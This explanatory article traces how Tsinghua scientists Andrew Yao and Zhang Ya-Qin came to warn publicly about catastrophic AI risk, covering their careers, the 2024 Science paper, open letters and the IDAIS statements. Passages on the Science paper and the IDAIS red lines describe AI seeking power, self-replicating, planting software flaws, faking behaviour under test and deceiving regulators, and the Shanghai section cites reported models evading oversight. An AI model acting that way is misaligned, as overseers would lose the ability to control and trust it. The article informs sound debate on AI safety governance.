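# Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin on catastrophic AI risk

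## Who Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao (姚期智) and Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) are computer scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing who have publicly warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Yao is a theorist who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Zhang is an engineer and executive who spent 16 years at Microsoft and five as president of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In 2023 they helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists meet and sign joint statements. In 2024 they co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks for the journal *Science* with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks.

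Both men made their names in the United States and have spent years building up the industry they warn about. So it is not obvious whether China is the source of their worry about catastrophe or only where they voice it.

### Andrew Yao

Yao was born in Shanghai in 1946 and grew up in Hong Kong and Taiwan. He moved to the United States in 1967, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad*, and earned a doctorate in physics at Harvard in 1972. In his lecture on the Kyoto Prize's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao* page, he recalls coming across computer science by chance and deciding to switch. He earned a second doctorate at the University of Illinois in 1975. His official CV, Tsinghua University's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, then lists posts at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Stanford again and, from 1986 to 2004, Princeton. He credits two American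 mentors, the physicist Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Donald Knuth, and published with both.

Yao won the 2000 Turing Award for his work on the theory of computation, in particular on communication complexity, cryptography and pseudorandom numbers. Communication complexity, a field Yao started, is the study of how little two or more parties need to communicate to compute something together. Suppose two people hold long files and want to know whether the files are identical. To be certain, they must exchange about as many bits as a file contains, but a short random fingerprint is enough if they accept a tiny chance of error.

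Cryptographers can prove a code secure even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, because the proof doesn't depend on how an attack works. They first define what would count as breaking the code and how much computing the attacker may use. The usual limit is "polynomial time", where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. They then prove that any attacker who succeeds within those limits could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe to be infeasible, such as factoring the product of two enormous primes. The guarantee would no longer hold if that problem turned out to be easy.

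Yao's work on random numbers is an example of this method. A computer program cannot produce true randomness by itself, so it stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits that looks random. Before Yao, the quality of such a generator was "an empirical opinion", according to Tsinghua University's award announcement, *Princeton University's Andrew Chi Chih Yao Wins the ACM's 2000 A. M. Turing Award* (2001). Yao defined a generator as good if no polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from truly random bits. Nobody can run every such test, but Yao proved that passing one is enough. This is the "next-bit test" of Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali, which checks whether someone who has seen the first bits of the string can guess the next one better than chance.

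Suppose a test can distinguish a generator's *n*-bit output from coin tosses, so that its chance of giving a "yes" differs by ε between the two. Replacing the coin tosses with the generator's bits one at a time changes that chance by ε over *n* swaps, so at least one swap must account for ε/*n* or more. At that position the test's result depends on whether the next bit is genuine, and anyone can use that dependence to predict the bit. A generator whose next bit nobody can predict therefore passes every feasible test. Yao also linked such generators to one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, since a good generator follows from any one-way function.

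Yao left Princeton for Tsinghua University in 2004. According to a Tsinghua profile, he founded an elite undergraduate computer science programme there in 2005, known as the "Yao Class", followed by the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) in 2011 and a second elite programme, for AI, in 2019. Some of his former students started the software company Megvii and the self-driving company Pony.ai. The Wire China's *Tsinghua's Central Role in China's AI Revolution* (2026) describes the university as one of the main drivers of the country's boom in AI talent. TIME's *Andrew Yao* (2024) reports that President Xi Jinping praised his teaching and research that year.

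Yao has been dean of IIIS since January 2011 and dean of Tsinghua's College of AI since the university set it up in April 2024. According to Tsinghua's website, the college aims to make breakthroughs in the foundations and architecture of AI and to train top talent, so his newest post is at least as much about making AI stronger as about making it safe. He also founded the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (上海期智研究院), whose name contains his given name. The evidence that he still heads it is weaker. He is named as its president in notices from September and October 2025, on an unofficial copy of the institute's website.

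English-language writers sometimes confuse Andrew Yao with Shing-Tung Yau (丘成桐), the mathematician and Fields medallist. Both work at Tsinghua and have past ties to Harvard, but their Chinese surnames are different characters.

### Zhang Ya-Qin

Zhang entered the University of Science and Technology of China in 1978 at age 12, the youngest college student in the country, according to the profile *Ya-Qin Zhang* by the Committee of 100, a non-profit that promotes US-China exchange. He went to Washington in the mid-1980s and earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at George Washington University in 1989. In George Washington University's *Ya-Qin Zhang*, he says the university "completely transformed my life".

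For most of the next decade, Zhang worked on digital video at two American industrial laboratories, GTE Labs and Sarnoff. Uncompressed high-definition video takes about 1.5 billion bits per second, but an American digital television channel carries fewer than 20 million. Compression closes this gap. Successive frames are nearly alike, so the encoder sends one frame in full and then mostly describes which blocks of the picture have moved or changed. It also discards detail that the eye will hardly miss. Zhang's contributions became part of international standards. In 1997, at 31, he became the youngest fellow in the history of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the main professional body in his field.

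Zhang joined Microsoft in 1998. He ran its Beijing laboratory, Microsoft Research Asia, and chaired Microsoft China. He also built up an Asian research and development group that now has more than 8,000 people. From September 2014 to October 2019 he was president of Baidu, where his responsibilities included cloud computing, AI chips and self-driving cars. That December, Yicai Global's *Baidu Ex-President Zhang Yaqin to Take Up Tsinghua University Chair* reported his move to the university.

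Zhang has a large stake in the success of AI. In 2020 he founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), which runs joint projects with more than 20 large companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu, and sends its students to work inside them. In an interview with the Chinese business outlet Waves, 海若镜's *对话张亚勤* (2026), AIR said that ten companies had come out of the institute, with about 15 billion yuan raised and a combined valuation of 150 billion. Zhang played the figures down, saying that research comes first and that such a valuation does not mean much.

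Zhang's correct present title is founding dean. Tsinghua University's *Ya-Qin Zhang* and its June news item *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) both list him as founding dean and chair professor. The university's *About Dean* lists Yang Liu, a specialist in natural language processing, as dean from 2025 onwards. Press usage varies. The *China Economic Times* interview with Zhang on the portal NetEase, 网易's *时报访谈丨张亚勤院士：任何时候都不能只看AI机会而忽视风险* (2026), uses both "dean" and "founding dean", while a photo caption in the business magazine Caixin, in 财新网's *张亚勤：AI智能分布将出现三类二八分化* (2026), uses only "dean".

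### The terms of the debate

The warnings that the two men have signed or spoken use a handful of terms that are easy to run together.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a whole society or larger, such as mass deaths or the collapse of critical services. An AI-run cyberattack that cut off a country's power and water for weeks would be a catastrophe. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. An engineered disease that killed everyone would be an example.

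Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, a company might order its system to stop and discover that the system has copied itself onto computers the company cannot reach. This need not be an existential disaster, or even a catastrophic one, if people regain control in time.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. A single AGI system could, for instance, do the work of both a tax lawyer and a pharmacologist. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. It would surpass people in science, business and military strategy by as much as chess programs surpass grandmasters at chess.

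TIME describes Yao as vocal about future systems that might carry out cyberattacks on their own or help people make weapons of mass destruction. A terrorist could cause a catastrophe by building such a weapon with the help of an obedient AI, without anyone losing control of the AI. Many people take that danger seriously but think runaway AI is science fiction. Signing a warning about misuse is therefore weak evidence that someone fears loss of control, and even weaker evidence that he expects extinction.

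### Imported or homegrown?

Chinese concern about AI catastrophe could be imported, with its arguments, wording and venues coming from Western researchers, or it could be homegrown, arising from Chinese scientists' own work and debates. Concern that depends on foreign invitations may fade when the invitations stop, and a sceptical official in Beijing can dismiss it as a foreign agenda. Homegrown concern should last longer and be harder to dismiss.

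Evidence that the warnings were imported from the West would mostly be traceable borrowing, such as an argument or phrase that appears first in a Western text and later in a Chinese speech. Other evidence would be a speaker who raises the subject at meetings held by Western organisations but not with Chinese audiences, or warnings that begin only after the collaborations do.

The best evidence for the homegrown view would be a warning given in Chinese, to a Chinese audience, before the joint papers and meetings. It would rest on the speaker's own technical work or answer another Chinese scientist. Disagreement with colleagues is also informative, because someone who merely relays their views has no reason to refuse a letter they have signed or to propose a remedy they have not thought of.

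None of these tests is conclusive. Scientists in Beijing and Montreal watch the same AI systems improve and may independently reach the same conclusion, so similar arguments at similar times do not prove copying. People also sincerely hold many beliefs they got from others, so the origin of a belief doesn't show whether it is sincere.

The tests are harder than usual to apply to Yao and Zhang because so much of what is "their own" took shape in America or in American institutions. Yao spent 37 years in the United States. If he now argues about AI from the standpoint of provable security, he is drawing on his own work, most of which he did in California and New Jersey. His CV also lists a 2024 paper with Carsten Baum and others on a cryptographic system meant to screen DNA synthesis orders for dangerous sequences while keeping customers' designs private. The paper applies cryptography to a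 catastrophic risk and is better evidence of his personal engagement than a signature on a letter, but we can learn little about China from it.

Yao and Zhang have different official standing in China. The Chinese Academy of Sciences elected Yao as a foreign member in 2004 and lists him as a full member from 2016; the Taiwanese writer 陳榮祥 (2026) reports in *知彼知己* that Yao gave up his US citizenship. Zhang is still a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and Tsinghua University (2025) announced that he had received the Friendship Award, the Chinese government's highest prize for foreign experts. Discussions at Chinese institutions can also include foreign scientists. Tsinghua University's *Academic Members* lists both men at the university's institute for international AI governance alongside Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who co-founded IDAIS with them and Bengio.

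The 网易 interview shows how closely the strands can be connected. Zhang recalls that more than 20 years ago his team at Microsoft Research Asia needed three months to build a digital double with his face and voice. The same job now takes seconds, and he tells the story as a warning about misuse. He is drawing on first-hand experience of working in Beijing for an American company. In the same interview he borrows a comparison from Hinton, who asked whether frogs or humans would be in charge now if frogs had created humans. The article also traces his alertness back to the 2019 meeting at Davos, before IDAIS existed. But he was recalling the meeting seven years later, and the executives there were discussing the responsibility of big companies that hold a lot of data, after Facebook's data leak, rather than human extinction.

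## The 2024 Science paper and the open letters

The fullest warning that carries both men's names is a short paper in *Science*. The first version, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues' *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, had 24 authors and appeared online as a preprint in October 2023, the month of the first IDAIS meeting, according to Tsinghua University. *Science* published the final version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, with one more author, Trevor Darrell of Berkeley, on 20 May 2024, the day before a government summit on AI safety opened in Seoul.

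Three of the 25 authors, Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan (薛澜), are at Tsinghua. Yao is listed third, after Bengio and Hinton, and Zhang is eighth, next to Xue, a public policy scholar who heads the university's institute for international AI governance. Another author, Gao Qiqi, works at the East China University of Political Science and Law.

The order of names doesn't reliably show who wrote the paper. The last two authors, Jan Brauner of Oxford and Sören Mindermann of Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, are marked with asterisks, which the preprint defines as "equal contribution". In machine learning, that mark usually goes to the people who did most of the work, so Brauner and Mindermann probably led the writing. Neither the preprint nor the published version says who drafted which passage. On a page about the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, a member of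 the team answers what seems to be a question about listing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had died before publication. The team member recalls that the other authors weren't asked to approve the final edits either. Yao and Zhang therefore probably approved a late draft, but not every word of the published text.

The reference list is a better clue to where the ideas came from. None of its 95 entries is by Yao or Zhang, while several of their co-authors cite their own work on how people might lose control of AI. On systems that resist being switched off, the main source is a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three of the Berkeley authors, including Russell. On systems that fake good behaviour during tests, Mindermann co-wrote two of the three sources. The final version does cite two of Xue's papers, from the journal *Chinese Public Administration*, for the point that rigid laws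 on AI soon go out of date. The preprint makes the same point without a source. This Chinese contribution concerns how to regulate AI rather than why AI might be catastrophic. The paper's theory of catastrophe looks mostly Western, although citations show only which sources the drafters had available, not what their co-authors already believed.

### Why the authors expect trouble

Bengio and colleagues begin with the speed of AI progress. They report that spending on training the most advanced models was tripling every year, while AI chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient each year. Together, these rates imply that effective computing power was growing about tenfold a year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5). This figure is rough, partly because the estimate for algorithms comes from a study of computer vision, not language models.

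The authors also thought that technology companies could afford training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than the latest ones. In a note, they compared the $113.8 billion in cash and short-term securities that Alphabet, Google's parent company, held at the end of 2022 with the cost of training GPT-4. One estimate put that cost at $50 million, while OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of more than $100 million for the whole process. AI was also beginning to speed up its own development by helping with programming and chip design. The authors saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level. They made no firm forecast, but they wanted governments to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people in many critical fields by the end of the 2030s.

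They argue that fast progress is dangerous because companies want AI that pursues goals by itself, and nobody can reliably choose those goals. Criminals could deliberately give a system harmful goals, and well-meaning developers could do so by accident because the reward they use in training usually captures only part of what they want. For example, a chatbot rewarded whenever users like its answers may learn to flatter people instead of informing them. Training data also never covers every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may behave quite differently in new ones.

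A system with a bad goal might then seek power to achieve it. It could win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself onto servers around the world, as computer worms have done for decades. It might also plant security flaws in the software it helps to write, and exploit them later. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" also describes how people could lose control without any plotting by the AI. If AI is faster and cheaper than human staff, a company or army that checks the AI's decisions may lose to a rival that does not. People might hand over control gradually, with a sensible reason for each step.

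The paper warns that either route could end in mass loss of life and "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". By co-signing it, Yao and Zhang endorsed a warning about existential risk, which goes well beyond misuse.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" gives no probability for any of these steps, so a sceptic could accept that each is possible and still think the chance of extinction is tiny. The paper argues that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. That is a reasonable argument for precautions if the danger is at least moderately likely, but it can't show how likely the danger is, since the same could be said of almost any imaginable disaster.

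### What the authors ask for

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" lists two groups of unsolved research problems. The first is about making AI reliably safe. Developers need ways to oversee systems that can produce false but convincing answers, to make systems behave predictably in new situations, and to understand how they work inside. They must also prepare for failures so far seen only in theory or in the laboratory, such as a system taking control of the channel that delivers its rewards.

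The second group aims to limit the damage while those problems remain unsolved. It includes defences against misuse and better tests for dangerous capabilities. Current tests can show that a system has a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out, because the ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. An advanced system might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

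"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety problems and to safe and ethical use. That is more than three times the 10 percent Zhang has proposed in his own speeches. The paper describes a third as comparable to spending on capabilities, which is true only if much of the remaining two-thirds is spent on something other than capabilities.

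They also want regulators to have far more money and talent than almost any existing plan would give them. A comparison often cited with this point comes from the University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), not from the paper. The US AI Safety Institute had $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, had $6.7 billion, or 670 times as much.

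"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" centres its proposals on rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. People can agree on such rules even if they disagree about how fast AI will advance. Until the laws are ready, the paper asks companies to make similar "if-then" commitments. For example, a company might promise that if its model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, it will not release the model until outsiders have checked its safeguards.

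Developers would also have to produce safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence and testable claims, that a system's risks are within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already work this way. Regulators would set the limits, have independent experts check the argument, and hold the developer liable if its claims were false. For exceptionally capable systems, such as ones that could evade human control, governments should be prepared to license development, restrict what the systems may do on their own, and halt development and deployment until adequate protections exist.

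"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" calls for developers to make a safety case showing that their systems will not cross certain red lines, but it also says that current tests cannot rule out dangerous capabilities. It argues that safety is easier to demonstrate when a system's capabilities are limited. That is true, but it leaves the most capable systems without an obvious way to pass. Until researchers develop adequate tests, strictly enforcing the safety case requirement could amount to banning those systems.

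The preprint already contained the one-third share, licensing and the if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues added safety cases and automatic triggers in the final version. In the preprint they wanted regulators to have access to advanced systems before deployment; in the final version they asked for outside auditors to have access from the start of development. They also changed "pause development" to "halt their development and deployment". They had first written that no comparable frameworks for governing AI existed, but later credited China, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom with useful first steps. They also replaced the claim that advanced AI "will" pose unprecedented problems of control with the claim that it "may soon" do so. Nothing connects any of these changes to Yao or Zhang in particular.

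### The Chinese translation

Tsinghua published a full Chinese translation of the paper by Bengio and colleagues alongside the English text. The translation is credited to Xue's institute and a Tsinghua research base for emergency management. An introduction describes the paper as led by three Turing Award winners, Bengio, Hinton and Yao, and identifies Yao as chair of the institute's academic committee. It does not single out Brauner or Mindermann.

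The translators kept the most alarming claims intact, including irreversible loss of control and human extinction (灭绝), but were less faithful to the proposals for government.

| Published English | Chinese translation | Literal meaning of the Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| "license their development" | 对这类系统的开发进行管理 | manage the development of such systems |
| "halt their development and deployment" | 暂停其研发和部署 | suspend their development and deployment |
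| "until adequate protections are ready" | left out | |
| regulators "can and should require" access for auditors | 可以要求 | can require |
| mandatory "whistleblower protections, incident reporting" | left out | |

Some of this is probably loose translation. "Suspend" is a fair rendering of "halt", and the translators also take liberties with passages that aren't politically sensitive. For example, they turn "no fundamental reason" for AI to stop at the human level into "no evidence" (没有证据) that it will. Whistleblower protection is a more sensitive subject in China, and its omission is harder to attribute to loose translation, but haste would explain it just as well as caution. There is no sign that Yao or Zhang worked on the translation.

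The translation also matters because it shows the two men's names above a warning of human extinction in Chinese, on their own university's website, so they endorsed the warning in front of Chinese readers as well as foreign ones. The text was still written in English first and then translated into Chinese.

### Three open letters

In May 2023, five months before the preprint, Zhang signed the *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center lists Zhang ninth, after Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies, among others. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, named three Chinese experts among the first 370 or so signatories: Zhang, his Tsinghua colleague Zhan Xianyuan, and Zeng Yi of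 the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Yao apparently did not sign. TechNode does not mention him, and he is not among the prominent names at the top of the list, where the organiser put the Turing Award winners Hinton, Bengio, Martin Hellman and Joseph Sifakis. He may have declined or never been asked. His absence is only weak evidence that he disagreed, since by October he had co-authored a preprint that also warned of extinction.

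Yao and Zhang both signed the second letter, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, as did Xue and several Chinese organisations, including the AI company Z.ai. The letter appeared on 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, and urged governments to agree on international red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists three organisers: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Berkeley centre that Russell founded. By mid-2026 the organisers reported workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty, but no agreement between governments.

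The letter does not specify which red lines should be adopted. The organisers suggest some, such as a ban on AI that copies or significantly improves itself without human permission. They credit this idea to leading Chinese and American scientists and cite the statement from the IDAIS meeting in Beijing. A Western campaign took up an idea from a meeting that Yao and Zhang helped to found, so the borrowing has gone in both directions. The organisers also suggest a ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, which would be a far more pointed demand for a professor in Beijing to make. But they say that the campaign endorses no specific red line and that their explanations may not match every signatory's views, so the signatures do not show that Yao or Zhang supports either ban.

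The third letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, followed a month later, on 22 October 2025. It came from the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, and calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed "safely and controllably", and also "strong public buy-in". The institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, names Yao among the signatories. The evidence for Zhang is a news report, Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, which says that both men signed. The newsletter lists only some signatories, so Zhang's absence from it is not evidence against the report.

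The same report attributes a warning about possible human extinction to the signatories. That passage is in the organiser's introduction, which describes concerns that others have raised, not in the signed statement. The text of the red lines call doesn't mention extinction either. Of the documents discussed here, only the *Science* paper and its preprint attach Yao's name to an explicit warning of extinction.

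### What a signature shows

The demands became much stronger over two and a half years. The 2023 letter called for AI risk to be made a priority but proposed no specific measures. The *Science* paper urged governments to prepare powers to license and halt the most dangerous systems. The red lines call was for an enforceable international agreement with a deadline, and the superintelligence statement called for prohibiting a whole class of technology unless two conditions were met. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the superintelligence statement as building on the center's own 2023 letter.

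The 2025 statement is a smaller step beyond safety cases than it appears. A safety case already puts the burden of proof on the developer, and a regulator who took it seriously would forbid superintelligence until somebody could make the case. Under the 2025 statement, a company would also have to persuade scientists in general, and the public would have to want the technology.

Different organisations wrote these texts and Yao and Zhang kept signing them, so the sequence is not a record of how the two men's own views hardened. Their repeated signatures are still some evidence that they supported the campaign, since either man could have stayed off the next list if he thought it had gone too far. Both had reason to hesitate: Yao leads a college that exists partly to make AI stronger, and Zhang's institute works with companies that would have to obey the rules. Zhang's May 2023 signature came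 before the preprint and the first IDAIS meeting, so those collaborations cannot have started his public concern. They may have started Yao's, or only given him an occasion to express it.

Signatures are much less informative about what people mean. Organisers keep such statements short so that people who disagree about nearly everything else can sign them. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) includes comments from supporters of the superintelligence statement, whose views differ widely. Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio talks about how to advance towards superintelligence safely. The actor Stephen Fry thinks there is no need to pursue it at all. Yao could have signed while holding any of these three views.

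A co-author normally takes more responsibility than a signatory, because a paper gives reasons as well as a demand, but the *Science* paper is closer to a long open letter than to a paper that Yao and Zhang wrote themselves. It has 25 authors, two of whom appear to have led the writing, and most of the others may not have approved the last round of edits. It has nothing on mathematical guarantees of safety, where one would expect Yao's influence to show. Neither man took the chance to explain himself when he signed the later letters. The red lines campaign published a comment from Zeng Yi, who wrote that AI red lines need "unity of knowing and acting", an echo of a classical Chinese doctrine, but it published none from Yao or Zhang. Neither is among the supporters Hardin quotes.

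## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao and Zhang had more say in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) than in the *Science* paper or the open letters, because they convened the first meeting, with Bengio and Russell, in October 2023. The group has met four more times and issued a signed statement each time.

### Who runs and pays for the meetings

The four conveners gave the first meeting its standing, but Western organisations arranged it. FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, says in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that it organised the event with Russell's Berkeley centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and the Ditchley Foundation. The foundation hosts private policy discussions at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped FAR.AI develop the meeting and then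 founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), the forum began as a FAR.AI project and had become an independent non-profit by May 2025. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on its board.

The grants on public record come from American foundations. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 for the forum's work on AI policy in general, according to a summary on its *University of Michigan Scalable Oversight Research* page. The forum says it takes nothing from corporate AI labs.

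Chinese institutions have co-hosted IDAIS meetings, which would make it harder for an official in Beijing to dismiss the forum as a foreign project on the basis of those facts. The Beijing Academy of AI co-hosted the second meeting. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao founded, co-hosted the fourth with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Involving his institute in this way takes more commitment than signing a statement. Tsinghua University reports that Yao's College of AI also held a safety seminar with a delegation from the forum in March 2026.

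| Place | Dates | Organisers' partners | Yao signed | Zhang signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park | October 2023 | CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | Yes | Yes |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Yes | Yes |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Yes | Probably |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes | Yes |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Yes | Yes |

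Zhang went to Venice, but the organisers' lists conflict on whether he signed there. An unofficial copy of the IDAIS website lists him as a signatory for Shanghai but not among the prominent participants, so he may have signed without attending.

### How the group agrees on a statement

The participants spend about a day discussing research and regulation, and turn the discussion into a text they can all sign. In Beijing and Venice, they presented the text to officials or other policymakers on the second day. In London, they drafted and signed the text over three days, according to Tsinghua University. The published accounts don't mention a vote or name a drafter.

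The working language seems to be English. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the Venice text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), which calls the English version the original and the Chinese version the official translation. The Chinese phrase for "responsible scaling policies" confirms this. The English phrase is an American industry term for voluntary promises to add safeguards as models become more capable. The translators rendered it as 负责扩大政策, roughly "policies in charge of expansion", which nobody writing first in Chinese would have produced.

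Parts of the *Science* translation were milder than the English, but the Chinese version of the Ditchley Park statement is stronger on existential risk. In the English text, the signatories believe that AI "may" pose such a risk in the coming decades, while in the Chinese text it "will" (将). This one-word difference may not mean much, because the translations contain clear errors. The London signatories wrote that trillions of dollars and millions of lives were at stake, but the Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

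The Venice recommendations also show a trace of late bargaining. Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the institute that hosted the meeting, reproduced them in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, in the magazine Noema. In his text, independent safety funds grow to a third of AI research and development. In the official version, they grow to "a significant fraction". Gardels probably had a late draft. The demand for a third had appeared in both the Ditchley Park and Beijing statements, so somebody apparently wanted the number removed. Zhang had a possible motive, since his own proposal is 10 percent, but nothing shows who asked for the change.

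### Ditchley Park and Beijing

The organisers released the statement from the first meeting on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories, including Yao and Zhang. Four of the 19 were working in China. The signatories warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and that there was "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether".

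The signatories wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including copies of open-source models, and to require independent audits. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. Developers would have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their most advanced systems would not cross a red line.

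The conveners' comments to the press differed in tone. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety before training a system, and Russell added that those who could not do so "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Zhang called for heavy investment in safety research and engineering, and Yao for working together as a global community. Only the two Western conveners talked about stopping anyone, though a sentence each in a press release is thin evidence.

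At Ditchley Park the signatories had not specified any red lines. In Beijing they proposed five, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** no AI system should copy or improve itself, or create systems of similar or greater ability, without people's explicit approval and help.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
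- **Assisting weapon development:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

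The ban on deception protects the other four, because a regulator cannot enforce them on a system that fools its testers. Two of the lines depend on vague words. A trading program gains money, and so influence, when it works as intended, and the signatories did not say how much would be "undue". The rule on self-improvement would let a company's AI do nearly all the work of building a successor, provided that people approved and helped. The signatories acknowledged that researchers still had to turn the lines into something measurable.

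Under their enforcement plan, governments would register large models and training runs at home and adopt rules that met a global standard. International auditors would check the rules, and a country that failed the audit would lose access to world markets for its AI. Developers would have to show that their systems stayed within the lines, for example through "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs".

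The demand for proofs would suit Yao, but it could just as easily have come from Russell's centre at Berkeley, whose stated goal is "provably beneficial" AI.

### Venice

The red lines did not specify who would check that countries and companies respected them. In Venice the group tried to answer that question, describing AI safety as a "global public good". In economics, a public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. Each country is therefore tempted to leave the expense to others, and all of them spend too little.

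The English version of the Ditchley Park statement uses the phrase "global public good", but the Chinese version has only "common interest" (共同利益). In July 2024 several Chinese institutions published a paper, with Xue Lan as lead drafter, that described AI safety as a global public good. Two months later the phrase was in the title of the Venice statement. Xue and his colleagues may have borrowed it from Ditchley Park, but they also helped to promote it.

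The Venice signatories proposed an international body through which national safety authorities would agree on registration, incident reporting and emergency plans. They also proposed tightening supervision as models improve. A model below an early-warning threshold would need only limited testing. A model above it would need more than tests, as in the *Science* paper. Its developer would have to submit a safety case, and governments could forbid further training or release until independent experts had approved the case.

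The signatories also wanted research into verification. If China and the United States agreed to keep dangerous models off the market, each would suspect the other of cheating, but neither would hand over its best models for inspection. The signatories hoped for methods that would let a government confirm test results without exposing the developer's secrets.

Cryptographers have worked for decades on ways to prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. Yao addressed a similar problem in a 2024 paper on screening DNA orders while keeping customers' designs private. This part of the statement is close to his expertise, though he may not have drafted it.

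### Shanghai

By the fourth meeting, in Shanghai, the signatories no longer described loss of control as a purely future danger. They wrote that some present-day systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, points out the change in its newsletter *Special Edition*. Its chief executive signed the statement, so it is not a neutral observer, but AI companies had by then published similar findings about their own models. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI of models that deceived people to reach a goal, pretended to share human values or got around oversight.

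The group made three demands. Developers should test and monitor advanced models before and after release. Governments should agree on red lines that other countries can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. Researchers should learn to build systems that are safe by design instead of adding safeguards afterwards.

Chinese participation had grown. By my count of affiliations, 15 of the 32 people on the unofficial copy of the list worked in China, compared with four of 19 at Ditchley Park. Two of the 15 came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank that helps set the country's AI standards.

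### London

In London, the group turned to the misuse of AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the text in both languages. The signatories forecast that criminals, terrorists and others outside government, even those with minimal capacity, would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year". They thought some damage was already likely, but that urgent action could keep it from becoming society-wide. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

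The forecast runs until April 2027. It will be hard to score even then, because the signatories did not specify which capabilities they meant.

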